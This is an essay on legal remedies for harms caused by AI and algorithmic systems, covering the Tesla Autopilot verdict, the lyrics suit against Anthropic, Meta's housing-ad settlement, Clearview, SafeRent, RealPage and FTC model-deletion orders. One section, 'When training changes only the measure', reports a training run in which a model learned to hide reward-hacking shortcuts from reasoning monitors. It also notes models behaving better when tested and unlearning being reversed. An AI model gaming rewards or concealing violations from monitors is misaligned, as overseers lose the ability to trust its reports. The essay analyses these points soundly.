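In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. They argued that the company had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had led them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, overriding the car's cruise control. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and McGee two-thirds. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the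 trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal, so the amount could still change.

The $243 million total is about 0.25% of Tesla's 2024 revenue, but it was for one crash. Awards of that size for all 13 fatal crashes in NHTSA's count would total more than $3 billion, though few of those crashes would lead to one, because juries differ, many inattentive drivers were the only victims, and most such cases settle. The verdict still gives every later plaintiff a stronger position in settlement talks.

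The recall changed the software of about 2 million cars roughly two years and four months after the investigation began. The verdict came more than six years after the crash and did not require Tesla to change any car. Autosteer's software did not prevent drivers from using it outside suitable highways. This was central to the plaintiffs' case, but neither the recall nor the verdict required Tesla to add such a restriction. The verdict compensated the victims, which the recall could not do, and punished Tesla for leaving out a restriction that the regulator had allowed it to omit.

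Tesla's later decisions are hard to attribute to the verdict because the company faced other pressure at the same time. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers, and threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars in the state. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing, and by February 2026 the department had dropped the suspension. The threat of suspension produced this change within about two months, although the department's case had begun in 2022. The verdict may have made Tesla more willing to give way, but the threat is the simpler explanation.

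The order of events also limits the comparison. Tesla knew about the Benavides lawsuit and others when it agreed to the recall in 2023, so the prospect of damages may have encouraged it to cooperate. By the time the jury reached its verdict, Tesla had already made some of the changes through the recall that a large award might otherwise have prompted.

### A recall before there is a fix

A manufacturer may discover a defect before it knows how to repair it, and the law on vehicle recalls allows for this. As Barker explained in the Firestone case, a manufacturer's notice to owners must include the earliest date on which it will remedy the defect, which implies that the remedy may come after the notice. NHTSA can reject that date.

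Wireless updates deliver repairs faster, but engineers still need time to develop them. An individual car owner who gets a recall notice before a repair is ready must choose between driving a car she knows to be defective and going without it. A company that runs its own fleet of driverless taxis can instead keep them away from the situations they handle badly until the repair is ready. Similarly, a chatbot developer that doesn't know how to stop its model from encouraging self-harm in long conversations can limit their length, or withhold the service from minors, while its engineers look for a better solution.

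Unlike a notice alone, such a restriction costs the company revenue, as a halt does, and so encourages it to find a fix quickly. A court that orders a developer to repair a behavior by a certain date could therefore also impose a narrow restriction until the repair passes its tests.

### Models that nobody can call back

A hosted model is easier to recall than a car, because nobody can keep the old version after the developer replaces it. Users who value that version highly can't choose to keep it and accept the risk, as owners can in Spier's buyback. Some users protested when OpenAI withdrew versions of GPT-4o. Businesses that have built products on a particular version may also need time to test the new one. A court that wants an immediate change has to weigh those losses, but it can be confident that the developer can comply.

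Downloaded models are at the opposite extreme. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's help. The developer can publish a safer version and remove the old one from its own site, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines or make anyone install an update. Users can keep sharing the old version, and with some further training they can remove its safeguards.

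A developer whose model has been downloaded is in a worse position than BernzOMatic. The 7,000 heaters that stayed in use would eventually wear out and could not be copied, as a model can. Most of their owners also had good reason to return them once they understood the danger, whereas a criminal who uses an old model to write fraudulent messages wants the version without safeguards. Even the duty to warn fits badly, because Section 10 depends on the seller identifying the people at risk. A developer may not know who downloaded its model, and the victims may never have heard of it.

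An injunction against the developer can therefore stop further releases from its own site, but neither an injunction nor damages can repair the copies already in use. Damages can still influence the decision to publish if the developer expects to be liable for what other people do with the weights and has the money to pay. Because the developer cannot rely on a cheap repair later, the substitution effect that Chen and Hua describe largely disappears, and each dollar of expected liability gives the developer a stronger reason to test the model before release.

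## Experiments on whether a model can be changed to order

A developer's control over a hosted model helps a court only if the court can describe the change it wants and somebody can check that the developer has made it.

### What an injunction has to specify

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires every federal injunction to state its terms specifically and to describe in reasonable detail, without relying on another document, what the defendant must do or stop doing. Otherwise a judge could punish a defendant for contempt of an order the defendant could not understand.

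The Fifth Circuit's *Myers v. Stephen F. Austin State University* (2025) shows how strictly courts can apply the rule. The university had dropped several sports teams, and a trial judge ordered it to "preserve" the women's teams while a discrimination case was pending. The appeals court vacated the order. The bowling team had stopped operating months earlier, and the order did not specify whether to hire a new coach, by what date, or how many competitions to enter. The court noted that such orders usually set benchmarks and deadlines.

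Injunctions involving software can also be too vague. In a trade-secret dispute over eye-care software, the Federal Circuit (2022) vacated part of an injunction because the order left unclear whether the defendant could keep using its own software platform. An order to make a chatbot "safe" would be at least as vague.

### Orders to systems that learn

Lemley and Casey (2019) write in *Remedies for Robots* that one advantage of injunctions against machines is that a machine will follow an order once someone has translated it into code, whereas a court can't be sure that a person or company will comply.

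People read sensible exceptions into orders. A driver told never to cross a double yellow line will still swerve across it to avoid a child, and the police won't object. A machine needs such exceptions in its instructions, and a judge is unlikely to think of them all in advance. Lemley and Casey describe engineers who were training a drone to fly toward the center of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back. The drone learned to fly out of the circle when it was far from the center, because that reliably brought it back inside.

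An order can also cause new harm. If a court requires self-driving cars to avoid hitting pedestrians above all else, the cars may crowd onto freeways or run into other vehicles. If a court bars the use of sex in a program that predicts reoffending, the program will overstate the risk from women, because men reoffend more often. If a court bars the use of race, the program may rely on something that closely tracks it, such as the street where a person grew up.

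Their point about common sense is now the most dated. A developer can tell a chatbot in plain English to interrupt conversations about suicide unless the user is writing a novel, and the chatbot will usually make the distinction sensibly. But Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, observes that a model can explain a safety rule well when asked and still fail to apply it in the middle of a task. The drafting problem has become easier since 2019, but a judge still needs evidence of how often the model complies.

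### Song lyrics and Claude

In October 2023 eight music publishers sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, over song lyrics. They listed 500 songs and said they controlled millions. They asked for a preliminary injunction that would require Anthropic to keep its existing "guardrails", meant to prevent Claude from reproducing lyrics, and would bar it from training future models on the publishers' lyrics.

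The parties settled the first part. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to maintain its guardrails and apply consistent ones to new models. Anthropic may change the guardrails if this does not "materially diminish the efficacy" of them. If the publishers report that lyrics are getting through, Anthropic must investigate and either say when and how it will fix the problem or say that it won't. The publishers can then go back to the judge.

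That arrangement leaves the engineering to Anthropic and gives the publishers a quick way to complain, but it records no failure rate and names no test set or auditor. Suppose Claude reproduced protected lyrics in 2 of every 1,000 relevant requests when the agreement took effect and 3 of every 1,000 a year later. The publishers could call that 50% increase material, but without a starting figure they would struggle to prove any increase. They had already told the court that the guardrails "appear far from perfect", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's account of the case, *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The agreement came more than 13 months after they first requested an injunction, and it mainly preserved what Anthropic was already doing.

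Judge Eumi Lee refused the second part in March 2025. The publishers' request could have covered hundreds of thousands of songs, including ones they had yet to acquire, and they gave Anthropic no definite way to identify them. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025) reports that the judge called the request's scope "elusive and poorly defined". She also found no irreparable harm. The damage to the publishers' reputation came mainly from Claude's outputs, and Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) notes that the agreement already covered those. Other developers were buying licenses, so a court could calculate the publishers' lost license fees and award them as damages.

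Li concludes in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* that unclear law, not technical infeasibility, is the obstacle to such orders. The ruling supports the point about unclear law but offers little evidence about feasibility, because the publishers had said they were not asking Anthropic to retrain or withdraw existing models. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether a developer could remove lyrics from a finished model.

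### Four ways to comply

A developer under an order to change its model has four main options, which it can combine.

| Method | What the developer does | Main cost | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Runs a second program that checks messages and blocks some of them | Extra computing on every message | Blocks harmless conversations |
| Further training | Trains the finished model on examples of the required behavior | Engineering, expert advice and testing | Changes other behavior unpredictably |
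| Unlearning | Adjusts the finished model to remove the influence of chosen data | Much less computing than retraining | Weakens the model on related subjects |
| Retraining | Trains a new model without the chosen data | Often months of work and, for a large model, a very large sum | Loses anything useful that the data taught |

Filters are the quickest to install, and developers have measured them fairly well. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards to test filters that Anthropic had built to block help with dangerous weapons. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, and increased the computation needed by 23.7 percent. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A filter for suicide conversations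 would probably make more mistakes, because a grieving user and a user in danger can write very similar messages.

Further training changes the model's own responses. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports tests of GPT-5 before and after the company retrained it with advice from clinicians. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of responses that met the company's standard rose from 77 to 91 percent after retraining. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the remaining 9 percent overstates how often the model would fail in ordinary use. But a substantial share of responses still failed, and the company wrote both the standard and the test.

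The side effects of further training are harder to measure because developers do not fully understand why training changes a model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common, and notes that qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion. A developer that promises a judge it will train against a behavior therefore cannot reliably predict what else the training will change.

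### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning seems to fit an order about particular data best, such as one covering the publishers' lyrics. Lemley and Casey warned in 2019 that making a system unlearn something might be impossible, depending on how the system had learned it. Later experiments suggest that developers can make a model output less of the information, but that much of it often stays in the model.

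*MUSE* (Shi, Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on news articles and Harry Potter books. Most made the model less able to repeat the text, but they often made it worse at other tasks. They also worked poorly when there was a lot of material to remove or when removal requests came one after another. A publisher with hundreds of thousands of songs and a growing catalog would need large removals and would keep making new requests.

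The removal can also be reversed by accident. Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, examined unlearning methods designed to protect a model's general performance. On average, the models retained 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83 percent after the researchers compressed them. A developer could therefore pass a court's test and later violate the order unintentionally by compressing the model. A court should have the auditor test the version that users receive, and test it again after each change.

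Reversing unlearning deliberately is even easier. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper, Kirk and colleagues (2025) undid leading unlearning methods with no more than 16 steps of further training. This matters little for a hosted model, because its users cannot retrain it, but it makes unlearning a weak safeguard for a model that people can download.

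Retraining without the data is much more durable. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained several models from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. The models were fairly small, though. A developer that had already trained a large model would have to pay for the whole training run again. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it or a search tool found it.

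Lemley and Casey add that even full control of the training data does not guarantee how a system will behave. This limits what a court can achieve by ordering a company to delete a model, a remedy American regulators have sometimes imposed, because the company's next model could behave the same way.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo, Bogen et al., 2024) explains why unlearning often fails to meet legal requirements. The paper distinguishes removing information from a model from suppressing it in the model's outputs. A filter can stop Claude from printing a song while the song remains in the model, which may satisfy a copyright order about outputs but not a privacy law that requires erasure. Removal does not guarantee suppression either, because a developer could delete every licensed copy of a song from its training data and the model might still reconstruct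 the chorus from reviews and fan sites. Cooper and colleagues also point out that the harm can depend on what a user does with an output, which no change to the training data can control.

The gap is wider for the chatbot that encourages a distressed user to harm himself. This behavior does not come from an identifiable set of training documents. It may come from a general tendency to agree with users, which also makes the chatbot pleasant to talk to. Unlearning and retraining would therefore help little, and the developer would have to rely on filters and further training, whose success depends on measuring the chatbot's behavior.

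### When training changes only the measure

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what can go wrong when a developer trains against a measurement. Models like Gemini write out their reasoning before they answer, and Google's engineers can read it for signs of trouble. Models sometimes take shortcuts, which means they get a good score without doing the task properly, such as by writing a program that passes the tests but does not work. In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning by accident.

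*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, from 100 to 126, silent shortcuts would have increased from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. An auditor who counted only the words would have reported a large improvement even though the model had become worse.

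This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any product. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the amount of discussion stayed roughly constant, so the penalty likely caused the silence.

Baum's model of incentives helps explain the result. In the model, an agent gains reward for completing a task and loses it when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If the agent gains 10 points from a shortcut and loses 30 if the monitor detects it, training favors the shortcut whenever the chance of detection is below one in three. Training can raise the agent's score by making it take fewer shortcuts or by making its shortcuts harder to detect.

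A court order could have the same effect. Suppose a judge orders a developer to halve the number of conversations in which its chatbot mentions suicide without giving a crisis line. The developer could comply by training the chatbot to avoid the word. Its figures would improve, but a teenager who wrote that he wanted to "go to sleep for good" might then get a sympathetic reply and no crisis line.

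### A vague order and a testable one

A judge who wanted to help users at risk of suicide might write:

> The defendant shall make its chatbot safe for users who are at risk of suicide.

A developer could not tell from this whether one bad answer in a million would put it in contempt. A testable version might read:

> A conversation fails if the chatbot supplies a method of suicide, encourages the user to attempt it, or discourages the user from seeking help. An independent auditor, whom the court appoints and the defendant pays, shall write 10,000 test conversations with users at risk, including long conversations and indirect language. The defendant shall not see them in advance. The chatbot passes if no more than four of these conversations fail. It shall not break off more than 2 percent of a separate set of harmless conversations about grief, medicine and fiction. The auditor shall test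 the service as users receive it, every three months and before any new version replaces the current one. The auditor shall also review a random sample of real conversations, with names removed. If the chatbot does not pass, the defendant shall withhold it from minors until it does.

The third term comes from a short calculation. Suppose the judge wants to keep out any chatbot that fails once in 1,000 conversations or more. Such a chatbot would fail about ten times in 10,000, and the chance that it would pass by failing four times or fewer is about 3 percent. One that fails once in 5,000 would pass about 95 percent of the time, so a developer well within the limit is unlikely to fail the test by chance. In a test of only 100 conversations, a chatbot that fails once in 1,000 would pass without any failures about 90 percent of the time.

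The fourth term addresses Lemley and Casey's objection that an injunction treats the forbidden harm as infinitely costly. Without this term, the developer could pass by making the model refuse to discuss death at all. Reviewing real conversations makes it harder to pass by training for the test, and courts can already order such a review. On the day Judge Lee refused the injunction, a magistrate judge in the same case ordered Anthropic to hand over a "statistically significant sample" of Claude's prompts and outputs, as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit* reports. Meta has already accepted numerical targets and an outside reviewer in a settlement over housing advertisements.

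OpenAI found that its clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. When the limit is four failures in 10,000, disagreement over borderline cases could decide the result. The draft's first term therefore covers only flagrant failures and leaves out clumsy or cold replies. Compliance is also harder to verify when models recognize that they are being tested, because they may behave better in the test than in ordinary use.

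A judge may also dislike putting a number on acceptable failures. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which came to 1.2 million of its 800 million users. If the chatbot failed one in every 5,000 of them, it would fail 240 people a week and probably still pass the test, so the order would appear to permit those failures. But no test can show that a chatbot never fails, so requiring perfection would amount to an order to halt.

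### Leaving the method to the developer

A court that awards damages avoids much of this drafting. It has to establish what happened to one person and what it cost her, and the developer can then choose whether to add filters, retrain the model or withdraw it. Under strict liability, as Lemley and Casey point out, the developer also decides whether a precaution is worth its cost.

That advantage shrinks under the rules that usually apply. In a negligence or design-defect case, the plaintiff normally has to identify a safeguard that the developer should have used, and experts argue about whether it would have worked. The court therefore examines the same technical methods. It has the benefit of hindsight, but its evidence may come mostly from one conversation.

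Damages also measure harm imperfectly, because a developer pays only for harm that victims can prove. Suppose a chatbot causes $100 million of harm a year and victims can prove a fifth of it, so the developer owes $20 million. The developer could halve that bill by preventing half the harm, but it might also be able to halve it by keeping conversation logs for a shorter time, so that fewer victims had evidence. That would shrink the visible problem without reducing the harm, as in Google's training run. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they have less control over what it chooses to record before then.

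The testable order also leaves the method to the developer, since none of its terms requires a particular filter or kind of training. But the developer no longer chooses how safe the model must be, and a judge has little basis for choosing one failure in 1,000 over one in 10,000. Lemley and Casey suggest judging a system by how safe it is compared with others of its type, which could help. If the auditor ran the same 10,000 conversations on competing chatbots, the judge could set the limit at a level that another company had already reached.

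## Court orders and settlements that changed an algorithm

The closest real equivalent of that testable order is a 2022 settlement between the U.S. Justice Department and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over housing advertisements. It set numerical targets for an algorithm's behavior and required an outside reviewer to check the results every four months. Other companies have settled by agreeing to stop serving certain customers, withdraw a score or delete a model. There is usually much less public evidence of what happened after those settlements.

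### Meta's housing advertisements

An advertiser on Facebook chooses which users are eligible to see an ad, and Meta's algorithm then selects which of them see it. Even if a landlord aimed an ad at everyone in a city, the algorithm might show it mostly to white users because it predicted that they were more likely to click. Other users would miss a chance to rent the home without knowing the ad existed.

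The Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint against Meta in August 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022) lists the three allegations that followed: Meta let housing advertisers include or exclude people using categories related to race, sex and other protected traits; its tool for finding users who resembled an advertiser's customers relied partly on those traits; and its ad delivery algorithm did too. Meta denied breaking the law. According to ProPublica, the case was the federal government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

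Meta had already changed its targeting options in 2019 to settle a private lawsuit. It removed the suspect categories for housing ads and modified the tool for finding similar users. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later audit, which found that the modified tool still produced biased audiences. Lemley and Casey had warned that an algorithm that cannot use a trait may rely on something that closely tracks it. The 2022 settlement therefore also regulated who saw the ads.

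Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act and about 30 seconds of its revenue that year. It also agreed to stop using its Special Ad Audience tool for housing ads and to build a Variance Reduction System that would bring each ad's audience closer to the group the advertiser had chosen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) gave the two sides about six months to agree on how well the system must work. If they failed, the agreement would lapse and the government could sue again. They agreed in January 2023, after a short extension.

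The targets concern the gap between the people who could have seen an ad and the people who did, counting each display of the ad separately. If men and women in the eligible group each normally see half of all ads, but an ad goes 40 percent to men and 60 percent to women, the gap is 10 percentage points. In general, if *eᵢ* is group *i*'s share of the ads that eligible users saw over the previous month, and *dᵢ* is its share of the displays of the housing ad, the gap is

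½ Σ |eᵢ − dᵢ|.

Meta's system measures this while an ad is running and adjusts its bids on the advertiser's behalf to show the ad to particular users. Meta relies on users to report their own sex and estimates race from surnames and zip codes. It uses the race estimates only for groups.

The settlement required a rising share of ads to have a gap of no more than 10 points, and a smaller share to have a gap of no more than 5. The latest results in the table are from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that served as reviewer. The figures are for estimated race, in housing ads displayed at least 300 times.

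| Period | Target for 10 points | Result | Target for 5 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 69.7% | 75.6% | 48.5% | 52.1% |
| May–August 2023 | 74.0% | 80.1% | 52.6% | 57.6% |
| September–December 2023 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| May–August 2024 | 80.1% | 83.8% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Guidehouse found that Meta also met the targets for the period missing from the table. Meta did better on sex than on race. By mid-2024, 93.7 percent of these ads had a gap between men and women of no more than 10 points, against a target of 90.2 percent.

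The results for race rose with the targets, and by the end of 2023 Meta was only 1.2 points above the main one. The results kept improving in 2024, after the targets had stopped rising, so Meta was doing somewhat more than the required minimum. The table has no figure from before the system started, so it cannot show how much of the original gap the system removed.

Enforcement would have been slow if Meta had missed a target. Meta would first have explained the failure and proposed a remedy. The parties could begin dispute resolution only after two failures in a row, or eight months, and the government then had to allow another 60 days for talks before going to the judge. The agreement set no fine for a missed target.

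The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the judge that the agreement and its injunctions against Meta, along with the court's supervision, would end on June 27, 2026. In May 2026, *Into the Unknown* (2026) still described the system as operating. Once the agreement expires, Meta will no longer have to meet the targets or provide the court with the reviewer's reports, though the government could bring a new case if housing ads became discriminatory again.

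### What the targets left out

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly in every category, but Guidehouse had little means of checking whether Meta had counted the displays correctly. It worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and tested Meta's method on artificial data, which could reveal an error in the arithmetic but not necessarily one in the counts. Meta had also proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, with the government's consent, and paid its fees.

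Imana and colleagues ran their own test by buying 36 pairs of identical ads and labeling one in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. In all 18 comparisons by race, the gap was more than 10 points without the system and less than 10 with it. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that ran under the system, which may make those ads look closer to the baseline than they were. Still, an ad for golf and one for a hair product associated with Black women both came within 10 points of the same racial mix, which is good evidence that the system works.

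Ads run under the system also reached 9.8 percent fewer people for the same money, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12 percent. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both of the groups compared saw it less. The gap between them narrowed partly because the group that used to see the ad more now saw it less, which doesn't improve anyone's access to housing.

The researchers then tried a simpler method, splitting an advertiser's budget between separate campaigns for each group. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The settlement let Meta choose its own method, but advertisers paid the extra cost, so Meta had less reason to look for a cheaper one. Requiring Meta to reach a minimum number of people, in addition to limiting the gap, would have given it a reason to look.

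Imana and colleagues also found two ways Meta could have met the targets without doing much good. The settlement counts displays, not people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect equality. It also counts every ad equally, so Meta could have made no changes to how the largest ads were delivered. The target for race allows 19 percent of ads to exceed the 10-point limit, and in a sample of about 33,000 political ads, used as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all displays. The researchers did not show that Meta had exploited either gap. A later order could close both by counting people and setting separate targets for large and small ads.

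### The same system without a binding target

Meta chose to extend the system to ads for jobs and credit, for which the settlement set no targets. This allows a rare comparison between an order and a voluntary promise involving the same company and technology.

Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label with three audiences. Without the system, 60 to 65 percent of the people who saw the ad were Black. That share was 43 to 44 percent under the housing label, close to the estimated baseline of 42 percent, and 55 to 60 percent under the job and credit labels. The voluntary version therefore closed only part of the gap, and its results stayed outside the limit that applied to housing.

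The experiment used only one ad and three audiences, and Meta may have had technical reasons for treating the categories differently. But the most obvious difference between the categories is that a court could enforce the targets for housing. If that explains the result, the court order led to an improvement that goodwill and bad publicity had not produced.

Damages would have struggled to achieve what the order did. A renter who never saw an ad does not know that she has a claim, let alone what the lost apartment was worth to her. The civil penalty required no such proof, but Congress had capped it at an amount that was negligible for Meta. The case therefore shows that an order worked better than weak financial pressure, but not whether it would have worked better than damages equal to the harm.

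### Two settlements with Clearview AI

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites and built a search engine that identifies people from photos of their faces. It sold access to police forces and, at first, to some private companies. An Illinois law requires companies to get consent before collecting this kind of face data, and lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Two groups of plaintiffs sued under that law and obtained nearly opposite remedies.

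The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several community groups settled with Clearview AI in May 2022 for restrictions instead of damages. Clearview agreed never to sell its face database to most private businesses in the United States. It also agreed that for five years it would not sell to any government agency in Illinois and would let the state's residents block searches for their faces. It had to spend $50,000 advertising that option.

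The ACLU settlement restricted who could use Clearview's database, which protected people whom the company would never have compensated, including those outside Illinois. It left Clearview's main business intact, since federal agencies and police outside Illinois could keep buying access. Clearview's lawyer, Floyd Abrams, said the settlement required no material change to the company's business model. The company also remained free to enlarge the database, which by Clearview's count grew from about 20 billion images in 2022 to more than 50 billion by 2025.

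The second settlement, which a federal judge in Chicago approved in March 2025, was for damages. Clearview could not have paid a large award, or even the cost of defending the case through trial, so the victims received a right to 23 percent of the company's value. That right was worth about $52 million at Clearview's most recent valuation of $225 million. The victims would collect if Clearview went public, was sold or closed, but their representative could choose a share of its revenue instead.

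More than 20 state attorneys general objected, partly because the settlement did not restrict Clearview's conduct and partly because victims would now profit from the company's growth. The objection about incentives is strong, because Clearview's owners still gain by collecting more faces. They give up 23 percent of the company whatever they do next, and they keep 77 cents of every dollar that a larger database adds to its value. Damages for each new face would have made expansion expensive, but Clearview did not have the money to pay those either.

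The stake may do more to deter other companies. An investor in a face-recognition start-up now has reason to fear losing a quarter of the company's value, even if the company has no cash to seize. That is more than most judgment-proof companies stand to lose, though it could still be less than the company gains from breaking the law.

### SafeRent's scores and RealPage's rents

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment with a housing voucher that would have covered most of her rent. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a score below the building's minimum, and the building's management turned her down. She sued, arguing that the score relied heavily on credit history and ignored the voucher, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

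SafeRent settled without admitting fault, and a judge approved the terms in November 2024. It paid about $2.3 million, nearly half of which went to the plaintiffs' lawyers. It also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords a score, or a recommendation to accept or decline, for applicants with vouchers, unless outside experts had validated a new score.

That change is easy to check by looking for a score on the report. It is harder to tell whether the change helps applicants, since a landlord still receives the credit record and can reject someone over the same old debt that would have lowered her score. Answering that would require comparing how often landlords accepted voucher holders before and after the settlement, and the case has produced no public figures like Guidehouse's.

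RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued it, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and so helped them keep rents high together. That year, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing algorithms cost American renters at least $3.8 billion in 2023.

The public and private cases produced different remedies. In a proposed consent order of November 2025, RealPage agreed that its software would no longer use competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent. It could still train its models on such data once the data were at least a year old. It would also remove features that discouraged landlords from cutting rents and accept a court-appointed monitor, but it paid the government nothing. To settle a class action, 26 landlords agreed to pay tenants more than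 $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager.

The landlords' payment was less than 4 percent of what such software was estimated to cost tenants in a single year. The two figures cover different landlords and software, and the plaintiffs might have lost at trial, but the gap is large enough to suggest that landlords could pay damages and still profit from the practice. The consent order restricts the software's inputs, as Meta's 2019 settlement did, but sets no target for its outputs. A monitor can check which data RealPage uses much more easily than estimate what rents would have been without the software. But if the software can push rents up using public data, RealPage could obey the order while tenants kept overpaying.

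### Why companies agreed to these terms

A company settles when the terms cost it less than it expects to lose by fighting, and Clearview's lawyer came close to saying this about his own client. If ten companies faced similar lawsuits, and the change the plaintiffs wanted would be cheap for five and ruinous for the other five, the first five would be likely to accept it. The others would go to trial or pay to avoid making the change. Anyone who studied only the settlements that changed an algorithm would therefore conclude that such changes are affordable and that companies usually cooperate, because the sample would leave out the companies that resisted.

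The bias could also go in the opposite direction and make damages look less effective than they are. A company will pay a modest sum to avoid a trial and an order, so settlements seldom include the largest awards, which would change its behavior the most.

These systems are also much simpler than a chatbot. SafeRent's software produces a score, RealPage's produces a rent, and the Meta settlement covered only two traits of the people shown one kind of ad. Even so, negotiators who had spent more than three years on the Meta case wrote targets that the company could have met by showing one woman the same ad 100 times. An order about a chatbot's conversations with suicidal users would have to cover far more kinds of behavior and would probably leave more gaps.

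### Orders to delete a model

Some orders require a company to delete the model itself. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces these orders to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law. In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had taken data from Facebook users, to destroy the data and anything it had built from them. Deleting only the data would have let the firm keep most of the benefit, because a trained model still works after its training data are deleted.

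The FTC's case against Everalbum is a strong example of model deletion as a remedy. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop face-recognition software, which it sold to other businesses. The FTC alleged that the company had misled customers about face recognition and had kept their photographs after they closed their accounts. The 2021 settlement imposed no fine but required Everalbum to delete the photographs and the models it had built with them, and to confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so.

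The customers' photographs were central to the software, so deleting the models took away roughly what Everalbum had gained by deceiving those customers. The FTC did not have to value the models or find out whether the company could pay for them, which makes deletion useful against a company with valuable software and little cash.

The order to delete its models may have cost Everalbum very little. By the time of the settlement, the company had closed the app, renamed itself Paravision and released a newer model that it said used none of the customers' photographs. AI developers replace their models often, and an investigation can take years, so an order may destroy only a model that the developer has already stopped selling. The threat of deletion deters most when a regulator acts quickly or when the order also covers later models derived from the first.

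Deletion can also be far too harsh. The FTC's orders generally cover any model that came "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model on a billion photographs, and 10,000 of them are unlawful. If every photograph contributed equally, the unlawful ones added $1,000 of value. Even if regulators caught only one such developer in five, Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier would raise the right penalty to $5,000. Deleting the model would cost the developer up to $100 million.

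The photographs might be worth more than their number suggests, for example if they were the model's only pictures of a rare disease. But the usual law on taking back unlawful profits would require the plaintiff to show some such connection between the photographs and the profits. The FTC's wording does not require this, and it applies equally to a developer that included the data by accident and one that stole them. Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC's own cases so far were plausibly proportionate. He worries more about private plaintiffs, who could use the threat of deletion to turn a small claim into one that endangers the whole company. Justice Kennedy worried about the same bargaining power in *eBay*.

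One proposal would treat model deletion like other injunctions. A court would consider what the developer knew, compare the hardship to the plaintiff, the developer and the public, and ask whether a narrower remedy would work. No court had yet ruled on model deletion when the proposal was written. Machine unlearning would be the obvious narrower remedy if it removed data more reliably. Until it does, a judge may have to choose between ordering the deletion of a mostly lawful model and making the developer pay for the data it took.

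### Requests to destroy models in copyright cases

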